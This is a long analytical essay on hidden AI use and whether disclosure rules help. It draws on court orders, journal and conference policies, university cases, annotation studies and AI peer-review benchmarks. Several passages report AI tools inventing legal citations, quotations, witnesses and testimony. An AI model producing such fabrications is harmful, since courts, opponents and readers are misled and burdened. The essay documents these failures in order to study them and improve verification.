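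If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the day they fall behind by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito has not fitted this model to any real institution, and a one-month surge in patent filings does not establish a growth rate. The evidence is better on what happens when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

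### When several opinions come from one model

Journals and conferences guard against one careless reader by assigning several peer reviewers to each paper. If three reviewers each miss a serious flaw 40% of the time, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time when they work independently, but 40% of the time when they all rely on one model with the same miss rate.

Suppose that one submitted paper in five has a serious flaw, that a reviewer misses such a flaw 40% of the time, and that reviewers never object to a sound paper. If an editor receives three independent favourable reports, the chance that the paper is flawed is 1.6%. If all three reports came from one model, the chance is 9.1%. An editor who doesn't know about the model therefore accepts more flawed papers and underestimates the chance that each accepted paper is flawed by a factor of nearly six.

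Few conferences are likely to be at that extreme. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Suppose each reviewer has a 21% chance of having the same model write the review, and the model always gives the same verdict on a paper. All three reviewers then miss the flaw 7.7% of the time, not much more than 6.4%, because two or more of the three reports seldom come from the model. If half of all reviews came from the model, the figure would be 14.2%, so the harm grows faster than the use of AI. The true figure could be higher, since reviewers who write their own reports may also have consulted the model.

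Openly adding a model to the panel would instead reduce the chance that everyone misses the flaw. If the model had the same 40% miss rate and its opinion were independent of the other three, that chance would fall from 6.4% to 2.6%. The damage comes from replacing human opinions with the model's without telling the editor. Having several human readers doesn't guarantee that problems are caught, either. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, passed peer review with at least two references that were probably invented, according to figures that Naito cites.

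### Paid annotators and the data that trains AI

AI developers and researchers also depend on independent opinions. They pay people called annotators, often through online platforms such as Prolific, to label texts or write short answers. Researchers often treat the annotators' majority verdict as the correct answer when they train or test a model. If five annotators work independently and are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five rely on one chatbot that is right 70% of the time and gives them all the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

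Hidden AI use seems to be common among annotators who do written tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of such workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in just 1% of Prolific submissions, but the higher figures count workers rather than submissions, and they concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort.

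The people who commission this work often don't notice the AI, or can't be sure of it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from paid workers, 44 had observed AI use. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who may be better at spotting it or may have run more studies in which it could occur. The usual clues were a machine-like style and suspiciously fast work. Only nine of the 44 had heard about it from the workers, and six kept the AI answers in their data without marking or separating them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had not prohibited it.

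*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on how AI suggestions affect human labels. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five annotators read each excerpt and chose which of seven themes applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of friends and family. A theme counted as present if at least three of the five chose it.

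One group of annotators worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, which were listed below the excerpt, listed with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with another model and with conversations from Boston. The suggestions did not make people faster. In the New York tests, annotators averaged 54 seconds an excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions generally felt more confident, and they adopted them so readily that the overall pattern of labels changed significantly.

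Schroeder and colleagues then used the AI-assisted labels to evaluate language models, and the models' scores rose significantly. For example, suppose a model agrees with unaided annotators on 70 of 100 excerpts. If its suggestions lead most annotators to agree with it on 10 of the other 30, and the other labels stay the same, its score rises to 80 even though the model hasn't changed. This also distorts comparisons, because a rival model whose suggestions the annotators never saw will probably gain less.

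The higher scores don't prove that the assisted labels are worse. Several readings of a conversation can be reasonable, and annotators with AI help did not fail basic comprehension questions significantly more often than those without it. Some suggestions may have drawn their attention to themes they would have missed. But the scores no longer measure how well a model matches people's independent readings of the text. A new model trained on such labels will partly learn to imitate an older model, while its developer believes it is learning from people.

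Schroeder and colleagues could measure the inflation because they controlled who saw the suggestions and had unaided labels for comparison. Researchers whose annotators secretly consult a chatbot have no such comparison and may mistake the higher score for evidence of a better model.

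## The case for compulsory disclosure

The most direct remedy for hidden AI use is a rule requiring signers to disclose it. Supporters of such rules argue that reviewers have to choose what to check, and that the right choice depends partly on what an AI did. Usually only the signer knows that. The signer can disclose it in a sentence, whereas a reviewer might spend hours trying to work it out and still be wrong.

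Paul Crampton, then chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, said the aim of requiring disclosure was that the other side "could maybe pay more attention than they might otherwise have paid" to citations and evidence (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). His colleague Alan Diner hopes that opposing lawyers will do most of the checking (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*). Opponents have a strong motive to find mistakes, and the judges are short of time. The court expected about 24,000 applications for judicial review in 2024, four times as many as in a normal year before the pandemic.

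If disclosure were voluntary, a reviewer could not tell whether a signer who said nothing had avoided AI or preferred not to mention it. If everyone obeys a compulsory rule, silence means that the signer did not use AI. Diner also argues that a single rule is fairer, because lawyers from different provinces answer to different professional bodies and people who represent themselves answer to none.

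The weakest premise of compulsory disclosure is that the signer knows what the AI did. Nobody had told the chief constable of West Midlands Police about Copilot, so he told MPs that his force did not use AI. The Federal Court asks lawyers who take over a case to make their best efforts to find out whether earlier documents contain AI content, and Diner wants them to declare even a suspicion. A federal court in Colorado requires a signature from everyone who helped to draft a filing. Under a similar rule, the intelligence manager who had used Copilot might have been asked about it.

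### What courts demand

In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas, issued what was apparently the first American standing order on generative AI. (Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become the Norm in Legal Filings* dates it 2 June, but Willison (2023) had already quoted it on 31 May in *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative Artificial Intelligence*.) The order required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing, or that a person had checked whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr's reasons were that these systems invent quotations and citations and have sworn no oath to uphold the law (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces them).

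Starr's order requires certification but not disclosure. *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* (2024), the template from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, has lawyers certify in a single sentence that they either did not draft with AI or checked what it wrote. A lawyer who drafts a brief with ChatGPT and checks it therefore signs the same words as a lawyer who has never used it. The certificate lets the judge hold the lawyer responsible for an invented case, but it doesn't help anyone decide which briefs to read more carefully.

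The same district has since adopted a rule that requires disclosure. A party filing a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page under a separate heading, and the judge may order the party to identify the AI-written parts, according to the lawyer Yeary, who surveyed American court rules in 2026.

Other American courts make very different demands. In June 2026 *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, an online tracker from the law firm Ropes & Gray, listed 145 entries that require disclosure, verification or both; 357 that suggest caution; and 5 that prohibit AI. The tracker puts disclosure and verification in one category, so it doesn't show how many of the 145 require parties to tell the judge that a filing contains AI text.

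Yeary's examples show how much the rules vary. Judge Broderick in New York requires parties to disclose AI use and certify that they have checked the output. Magistrate Judge Kang in California requires them to name the tools and keep records of the AI-written passages and of every prompt, which amounts to a provenance record. Judge Newman in Ohio bans the use of AI to prepare filings but exempts search engines and Microsoft's office programs, and the Microsoft exemption might allow Copilot if read literally.

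Loose definitions can also make a rule too broad. Some orders require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, but UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to rank search results for decades. Taken literally, such an order would require almost every lawyer to make a disclosure.

*How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 167 of the 249 bodies had no AI policy, 19 required disclosure and 6 prohibited some uses. The 19 differ in what they require. The Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board requires one sentence saying that the party used AI, while the Alberta Utilities Commission requires the party to say which paragraphs involved AI and how. Ontario's civil courts instead require every written argument to carry a certificate that its authorities are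 authentic, whether or not AI was used.

The Federal Court has made its rule on declaring AI use more precise. According to Pharma in Brief, the first version, from December 2023, called for only a declaration in the opening paragraph that AI had generated content in the document. The current version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), has parties state whether AI helped prepare the whole document or only particular paragraphs, and its sample declaration names paragraphs 20 to 30. Parties must make the declaration when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when the AI only criticised or suggested changes to a person's own text and that person made the changes by hand.

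Diner advises people to ask whether the AI did something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior. On his reading, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare having done so, even after confirming that every case exists. But the notice exempts some "recommendations", and a lawyer could easily think a list of cases is one.

Under the notice, a declaration alone "will not attract an adverse inference". Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* describes June 2025 guidelines in which the court warned that ignoring the notice can lead to an order to pay costs. Macintosh Zheng recommends that other courts give the same assurance, on the principle that honesty about AI should never leave a party worse off than silence.

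The court can make that promise only on behalf of its judges. Its rule works by getting opponents to read declared filings more closely, and Yeary advises lawyers to use an opponent's statement about AI as a guide to challenging the filing and seeking sanctions. The extra scrutiny may do little harm to a party with sound citations, but a party can avoid it altogether by hiding its AI use.

### A constitutional challenge

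In the United States, a plaintiff argued that courts have no power to compel these statements. The order in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* appears to be the Colorado one that everyone involved in drafting must sign. It requires every filing to state whether generative AI helped prepare it. If AI drafted any of the language, the signers must also certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy and that the legal citations are real. Unlike with Starr's certificate, the judge can learn from this statement whether the party used AI.

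Hessert objected that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and denied him due process and equal protection. He also argued that it intruded on work product (material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot demand to see) and was legislating from the bench. Judge Nina Wang rejected all these arguments as "without merit" on 17 April 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026).

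Wang's ruling addresses the free-speech argument in one sentence, but the blog explains why the argument fails. Courts already require lawyers to state how many words a brief contains, when they served it on the other side, and who paid for a brief from an outside group. The First Amendment generally doesn't restrict such rules. It might restrict an order to express a political viewpoint, but a statement about how someone prepared a filing doesn't express one.

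The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The work-product objection would probably be stronger against an order like Kang's, since a lawyer's prompts can reveal which arguments she considered and which weaknesses worried her. A statement that she used ChatGPT reveals very little of that.

### What journals and conferences demand

Scientific publishers also have reason to want disclosure because a paper should acknowledge whatever contributed to it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, bases the disclosure rule in its 2026 policy on a duty in its code of ethics to acknowledge all contributions to the research. On this view, authors owe readers a disclosure even if it wouldn't change how peer reviewers check the paper. Authors cannot meet the duty by listing the AI as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, rules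 that out in its *Generative AI Policy* because an AI cannot take responsibility for the work.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* calls AI use "ubiquitous" and says that authors, peer reviewers and editors who use AI should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. One publisher's version, Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, tells authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the submitted work.

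A paper can be retracted because its author did not disclose AI use. COPE's retraction guidelines, which Library Learning Space (2025) reported in September, recommend retraction for any form of misrepresentation. The examples include fraud, fictitious authorship and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Read literally, this would cover using a chatbot to correct punctuation. But COPE lists undisclosed AI use as a kind of misrepresentation, which suggests that an editor should first ask whether the omission misled anyone. The guidelines are advice, and journals may apply them differently.

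ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model and threatened desk rejection (rejection without review) if they didn't. After complaints about AI-written submissions, the organisers repeated the threat for papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. But they said they would act only where the senior academics overseeing peer review found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. An author who hid extensive AI use but left no such errors probably faced little risk of rejection under this policy.

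ICLR 2027, whose submissions closed in September 2026, made an AI use statement a compulsory section of every paper. It also tightened its rule for peer reviewers. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a language model to write or edit a review to also submit an assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. The organisers can then compare that assessment with the final review, which they could not do if reviewers only had to admit using a model.

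Other leading conferences ask for less. NeurIPS required authors to describe any language model that formed part of their method, but they did not have to mention using one for writing, editing or formatting. An author who submitted the same AI-edited paper to both conferences without disclosing the AI use would therefore break the rules of only one.

### What universities demand

Students in Germany typically sign a declaration of authorship with their work. At TU Chemnitz, for example, they confirm that they wrote the work independently and used only permitted aids. Such a declaration can cover AI use without mentioning it, because a student who signs it and hands in a chatbot's text has made a false statement.

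Two students at the University of Kassel had signed declarations like this, one for a master's term paper in public management and the other for a bachelor's thesis in computer science. The university found undeclared AI use in both, failed them and barred the students from resitting, which ended their degrees. The students sued, and on 25 February 2026 the Administrative Court of Kassel upheld the exclusions, according to the OECD's *German Court Upholds Student Exclusion for Unauthorized AI Use in Exams* (2026). According to Acurio, a company that offers citation checking, the court held that it makes no difference whether unauthorised help comes from a person or an AI, and that a single undeclared use can be enough.

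Acurio attributes the outcome to the false declarations and says that AI use was not itself the offence. Hochschule Stralsund (2026), a university of applied sciences, reads the rulings as confirming that unauthorised AI use is serious deception and that excluding a student for it can be lawful. Under Acurio's reading, a student who declares AI use avoids the misconduct charge, but under Stralsund's the student also needs permission to use it. Acurio says that the rulings are not final and can still be appealed to the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse.

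A university also can't easily promise to treat disclosure neutrally, as the Federal Court has promised to do. A judge needs to know whether a legal argument is correct, and who wrote it matters little, but an examiner needs to know what the student can do. At Hochschule Stralsund, work no longer counts as independent if AI generated substantial parts of it, even if the examiner allowed AI. A student who fully discloses delegating work to AI may therefore provide the evidence needed to fail the submission.

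### What a useful statement contains

Once nearly everyone uses AI, a reviewer learns very little from a label that reads only "AI used". Suppose 95 of 100 papers involved AI and carry the label. In 85 of them, AI only polished the English, while in the other 10 it did most of the analysis with little supervision. Suppose also that 30% of those 10 papers contain a serious error, compared with 2% of the rest. On average, 4.8 of the 100 papers contain a serious error, including 4.7 of the 95 labelled ones. Seeing the label should therefore raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a serious error only from 4.8% to 4.9%.

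A label saying that AI did the analysis would raise the estimated probability that a paper is flawed to 30%. An editor with time to check ten papers thoroughly would find three flawed ones, on average, by choosing papers with that label. An editor who chose at random from papers marked only "AI used" would find about one flawed paper for every 20 checked.

Few rules on AI disclosure require detailed statements. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had such rules. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from the policies of professional societies, none of which specify what details a statement must contain. One society, the ACM, offers a sample sentence stating that ChatGPT generated "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc.", which would tell readers almost nothing about how an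 author who copied it had used ChatGPT.

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Participants rated disclosure most necessary for research design, such as developing a theoretical model, and least necessary for writing. Compared with a question that did not mention supervision, ratings were about half a point higher when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and lower by nearly as much when the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely.

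Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to extract and classify 13,867 disclosure statements, most of them from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and the rest from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers cared about least:

| What the AI did | Readers' average rating | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
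|---|---|---|---|
| Generated synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translated the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Wrote or edited code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Edited the paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

These figures don't prove that authors were hiding the uses that matter. Polishing is probably the most common use, and many papers need no synthetic data or translation. The survey is also better evidence about junior researchers than about experienced peer reviewers, because the participants' average age was under 27 and about half had less than a year's experience of peer review. Their ratings varied a good deal, so any list of tasks that authors must disclose will seem wrong to many of them.

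Readers and authors differed on what else a statement should say. Of the researchers surveyed, 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility for the result, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did. Most of the researchers (62%) wanted to know how people had supervised the AI. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, one of the two details the ICMJE asks for.

Even a complete disclosure statement can be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one that appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. In it, the authors say a language model polished the writing but had no part in the research, and they accept full responsibility. A detector flagged the statement itself as AI-generated. It may be true of all 95 papers, but readers have little reason to think the authors wrote it with their own paper in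 mind.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template for more specific disclosures. Authors would list the important tasks they used AI for and those they didn't, and explain how they checked the output, for example by having two people test the code. Their participants thought the list of tasks done without AI was the least necessary detail. But that list makes concealment riskier, since an author can excuse an omission as an oversight more easily than a false denial.

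The sample statement in ICLR 2027's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* is almost identical to this template. The organisers require authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design and the interpretation of results, among other tasks. They only recommend disclosure for polishing text or formatting references. An editor can learn much more from such a statement than from an "AI used" label, if the author fills it in truthfully.

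More detailed statements also reveal more about the author. A disclosure can help someone whom a detector wrongly accuses, because it sets out what the AI did before anyone asked. But a researcher who discloses that she used AI for translation may reveal that English is not her first language, which could prejudice a peer reviewer against her. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures about language help until peer review is over. ICLR 2027 instead requires authors to disclose translation in the paper itself, where peer reviewers can see it.

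## The case that reviewers do not need to know

Disclosure rules are meant to establish which tool a signer used and what it did. Critics of these rules think reviewers can manage without that information. One argument, common among lawyers, is that whoever signs a document answers for every word of it, so an invented court case deserves the same treatment whether it came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a faulty memory. The other is that a journal that checks every reference, or a teacher who questions every student, doesn't have to ask about AI.

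### The signer answers for every word

In American federal courts, this duty is older than ChatGPT. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign each filing. The signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A court can sanction a lawyer, law firm or party for breaking the rule. Rule 26(g) places a similar duty on anyone who signs documents in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

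Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, argued that existing rules made the new standing orders on AI redundant. Grossman and Brown are computer science professors at the University of Waterloo, and Grimm is a retired federal judge. They reasoned that a lawyer who cites cases from a chatbot without looking them up has already broken Rule 11, which requires a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer has also breached the professional duties of competence and of candour to the court, and can lose their licence for it. One judge's order is unlikely to deter careless lawyers if those penalties don't.

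Grossman and colleagues also thought the orders did harm. They objected to the loose definitions and the risk of exposing a lawyer's strategy. They also worried that some lawyers would avoid useful tools to be safe, and that people who can't afford a lawyer would do the same, even though they have the most to gain from the tools. Instead, they suggested that courts issue public notices about the risks or, where a court felt it needed a rule, adopt a single rule for all its judges after public comment.

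The redundancy argument is strongest against orders like Starr's, which require only certification, because a lawyer's signature already means that she checked her citations. It is weaker against disclosure requirements, which are meant to help opponents choose what to check.

The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman made a narrower objection on the day the Federal Court published its first notice on AI. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Sookman (2023) agreed that lawyers must verify a chatbot's output, but saw no convincing reason to declare AI use once a person had properly verified the text. The notice seemed to cover any AI-generated passage, however small, in any document prepared for the litigation, including affidavits and expert reports. A lawyer would have to find out whether her expert had used a chatbot for one paragraph, even if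 the expert had then checked it. Sookman thought that declarations about verified text could mislead readers and discourage the use of tools that make legal services cheaper. The court later exempted AI that only suggests edits, which addresses part of his objection, but a party must still declare AI-written text that a person has verified.

Sookman is right about text that someone has checked carefully. But the reader can't tell how carefully it was checked, and a lawyer who thinks the check was good enough may be sincerely mistaken. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which specialist AI tools for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools have probably improved since, but a lawyer who used one to "verify" a chatbot's case might have been relying on AI output alone. Reading the judgment itself avoids this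 problem.

### Two Nebraska cases

Twice in 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court has punished false citations without deciding whether an AI produced them. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in March, the husband's lawyer filed a brief full of invented cases and quotations. The lawyer denied using AI. His explanations included a cracked laptop screen, the wrong draft, and careless copying from the legal database Westlaw.

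The court did not believe the story about the wrong draft, but it didn't need to find out whether the lawyer had used AI, because its analysis would have been the same either way. It held that existing rules of conduct cover fictitious authority from any source, and quoted Grossman and colleagues: "It does not matter if [generative AI] told you so." It also agreed with courts elsewhere that a lawyer who fails to review a brief adequately can count as having made its false statements "knowingly", which makes it hard for him to defend himself by saying he believed the chatbot. The court struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. According to Divorce.law, which relays local news reports, he later dropped his denial, called his conduct a "grave error of judgment" and received a temporary suspension.

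*State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, is a purer example because nobody established where the errors came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got there, and said nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The court removed the two citations and the arguments attached to them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their filings whether or not they use AI.

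A disclosure rule would have achieved very little here. The lawyer had nothing to disclose if her denial is true, and nobody has proved it false. The court could enforce the duty to verify on the facts it had. An incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed *Smith* among its AI failures, even though its published criteria exclude false citations of unknown origin.

### What sanctions leave undone

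By the time a court imposes a sanction, the error has already harmed other people. In *Prososki*, the wife's side had to find the false citations and list them in a chart, nearly four weeks after the husband's lawyer filed the brief. The husband lost his appeal because of his lawyer's conduct, though the court checked the case for plain error and found none. A New York appeals court has observed that opponents and judges may spend "countless hours separating fact from fiction", in the words of NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a lawyer had to pay the other side more than $55,000 for time spent on AI fabrications. Such an award compensates the opponent, but not the court or the people waiting for their own cases to be heard.

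Sanctions also apply only to errors that someone notices. Law360 Canada describes a search that found 111 Canadian decisions mentioning fictitious cases, with at least 211 invented citations between them, but like the British counts, it leaves out any that nobody spotted. Missed errors weaken deterrence too. Suppose that checking a brief properly takes $1,200 of a lawyer's time. The $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous American case, outweighs the saving from skipping the check only if the chance of being caught is above 24%. If the chance is 5%, the fine would have to exceed $24,000.

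Suspension costs a lawyer far more than that, and courts do use it. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four hallucinated cases and had committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

Even so, the number of cases keeps rising. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a legal software company's analysis of Charlotin's database, counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, a pace of about 465 for the year. This increase casts some doubt on Grossman and colleagues' claim that the existing deterrents were adequate. It isn't decisive, because many more lawyers now use AI and many more opponents look for invented cases, so the error rate per AI-assisted brief could have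 fallen while the total rose. Many courts also had disclosure orders in force during these years, so the figures don't show that those orders worked either.

The view is hardest to defend for people who have no lawyer. They were responsible for the fictitious cases in 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions. A 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), found that they also accounted for most of the American cases. Later figures agree. Vaquill AI (2026) puts the American total at 1,492 cases, and the 582 decisions involving lawyers are about two fifths of that.

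The professional duties of competence and candour don't bind these litigants, who have no licence to lose. Rule 11 does bind them, but judges are reluctant to apply it in full. New York courts are not imposing big fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Another Bloomberg Law report, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, found only about 24 American litigants without lawyers who had faced any monetary sanction since mid-2023. Heavy penalties do occur. A Missouri court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 towards the other side's fees after he cited 22 fictitious authorities. But in a January 2026 case that Charlotin lists, a federal court in Florida counted a plaintiff's lack of a lawyer as a reason against sanctions, along with his attempts to correct the filing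 and his decision to drop the case.

This leniency seems fair, because a penalty can't deter someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases. But it means that signer responsibility is weakest where AI drafting has grown fastest, among people who filed complaints without a lawyer in the county the Stanford team studied. For them, a form that asks about AI use and explains why may be more useful than the threat of Rule 11, because they would read the warning before filing. The public notices that Grossman and colleagues proposed could give the same warning without asking anyone to disclose AI use.

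### Testing the work

A court or journal can check submissions itself instead of waiting for an opponent to complain. Citations are the easiest place to start. A program can extract each reference, look it up in a database, and flag any that it can't find or whose title, authors or year don't match. This works equally well whether a chatbot invented the reference or an author mistyped it.

*Prososki* shows how much this would catch. The court listed 20 authorities that the husband's brief had misused. Four of the cases did not exist and six had incorrect citations, so a simple lookup should have flagged about ten. The other ten were correctly cited real cases, statutes or court rules, so they would have passed. For eight of those ten, the brief had invented quotations, which a program could catch by searching the source for the quoted words. The remaining two were real cases that did not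 support the claims the lawyer cited them for. To find those, someone (or a good language model) has to read the case and understand the argument.

AI can invent things other than citations, and a citation check would not catch them. Olaque (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*, describes an appeal in a murder case for which the lawyer had ChatGPT summarise the trial. The summary included witnesses who did not exist and testimony that nobody gave. The right check was to compare the summary with the transcript, which the lawyer admitted he hadn't done.

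A journal can rerun a paper's code on its data and see whether the same numbers come out. This catches figures that someone mistyped or made up, but not a mistake in the analysis itself, which will come out the same every time. If the script silently drops every patient who left a drug trial early, the result may look much too good and still reproduce. To catch that, a reviewer has to notice a step that the paper never mentions.

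AI systems can now do some of this reading. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how many errors they catch by planting ten in each of ten open-access psychology papers. He drew the errors from a list he made of 62 types, ranging from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. His first set was too easy to catch, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting a key sentence instead of inserting a false one. He then gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, and had a language model judge which of their comments matched a planted error.

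| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning), the best | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool), the worst | 30 | 125 | Subscription |
| All systems together | 93 | – | – |

Running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors, but combining different systems did. Adding Refine.ink to the best model caught more additional errors than adding any other system, even though four of the general-purpose models caught more errors than Refine.ink on their own. A similar test by another group covered eight subject areas and had a best score of 71.6%, so the result doesn't seem limited to psychology. All these models now have successors, which may well do better.

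The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed from a paper the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their pre-registration (a plan filed before the study began). Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. If the eleven systems in the results had missed errors independently, each error would have had less than a one in 5,000 chance of getting past all of them, and probably none of the 100 would have. Seven did, so the systems tend to miss the same errors, and adding more systems won't necessarily help.

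The benchmark also does not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were wrong or identified real flaws in the original papers. If an editor needed five minutes per comment, a 30-cent review would take more than four hours to assess. Human reviewers did not take the test, so it can't show whether they would have done better. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have nonetheless announced a partnership to add Refine.ink's assessments to the submission process.

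These tools are useful for the question of disclosure because they treat every paper alike. At 30 cents a paper, a journal can afford to run one on everything, so it no longer needs a label to decide which papers to run it on, though it still has to decide how to use the editor's four hours.

### Testing the student

A teacher has a different problem, because teachers assign essays to see what students can do, not to get correct essays. When a chatbot may have written an essay, the teacher can look for better evidence of the student's ability.

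A supervised exam is the simplest kind of assessment in which the reviewer doesn't need to ask about AI use. If students write in a room without a chatbot, the teacher doesn't need an AI policy for that piece of work. But an exam measures what someone can produce in three hours, and a course may be meant to teach students to spend a month on a question, find sources and revise a draft. A department that replaces all coursework with exams solves the AI problem partly by giving up on those skills.

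With an oral defence, a course can keep the long assignment. The student submits the essay and then answers questions about it, such as why she rejected an alternative explanation or what evidence would change her mind. This applies the rough test for delegation directly, since she has to defend the content without the tool. The obvious difficulty is time, since fifteen minutes each for 200 students comes to 50 hours per assignment. Questioning a random tenth of the class takes five hours, and over eight assignments a student would still have a 57% chance of being picked at least once. The method also favours confident speakers, and a student can study an AI-written essay until she can defend it. Whether that counts as failure depends on the course, since she may have learned the history well without learning to construct an argument about it.

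A compulsory acknowledgement of AI use looks weak compared with these methods. The teacher usually can't verify it, and the students who delegated most have the strongest reason to leave it blank. If the teacher wants to know what students learned, even an honest account of how they used AI doesn't show that.

Students may also use AI differently if they expect to have to show their understanding later. A student who expects questions about her essay next week has a reason to ask the chatbot to explain a theory, not just to write the paragraph. An acknowledgement form gives her no such reason. The form can still help a teacher advise students on using the tools well, but it would work better for that as a voluntary, ungraded note.

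### Paying annotators for what a model can't supply

Exams and oral defences are too expensive to use on someone who labels comments online for a few pence each. Unlike a teacher, the buyers of these labels don't care what the annotator has learned, only whether the labels contain human judgement. Many annotators quietly consult chatbots, so *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score annotators that gives no credit for what a chatbot could have supplied.

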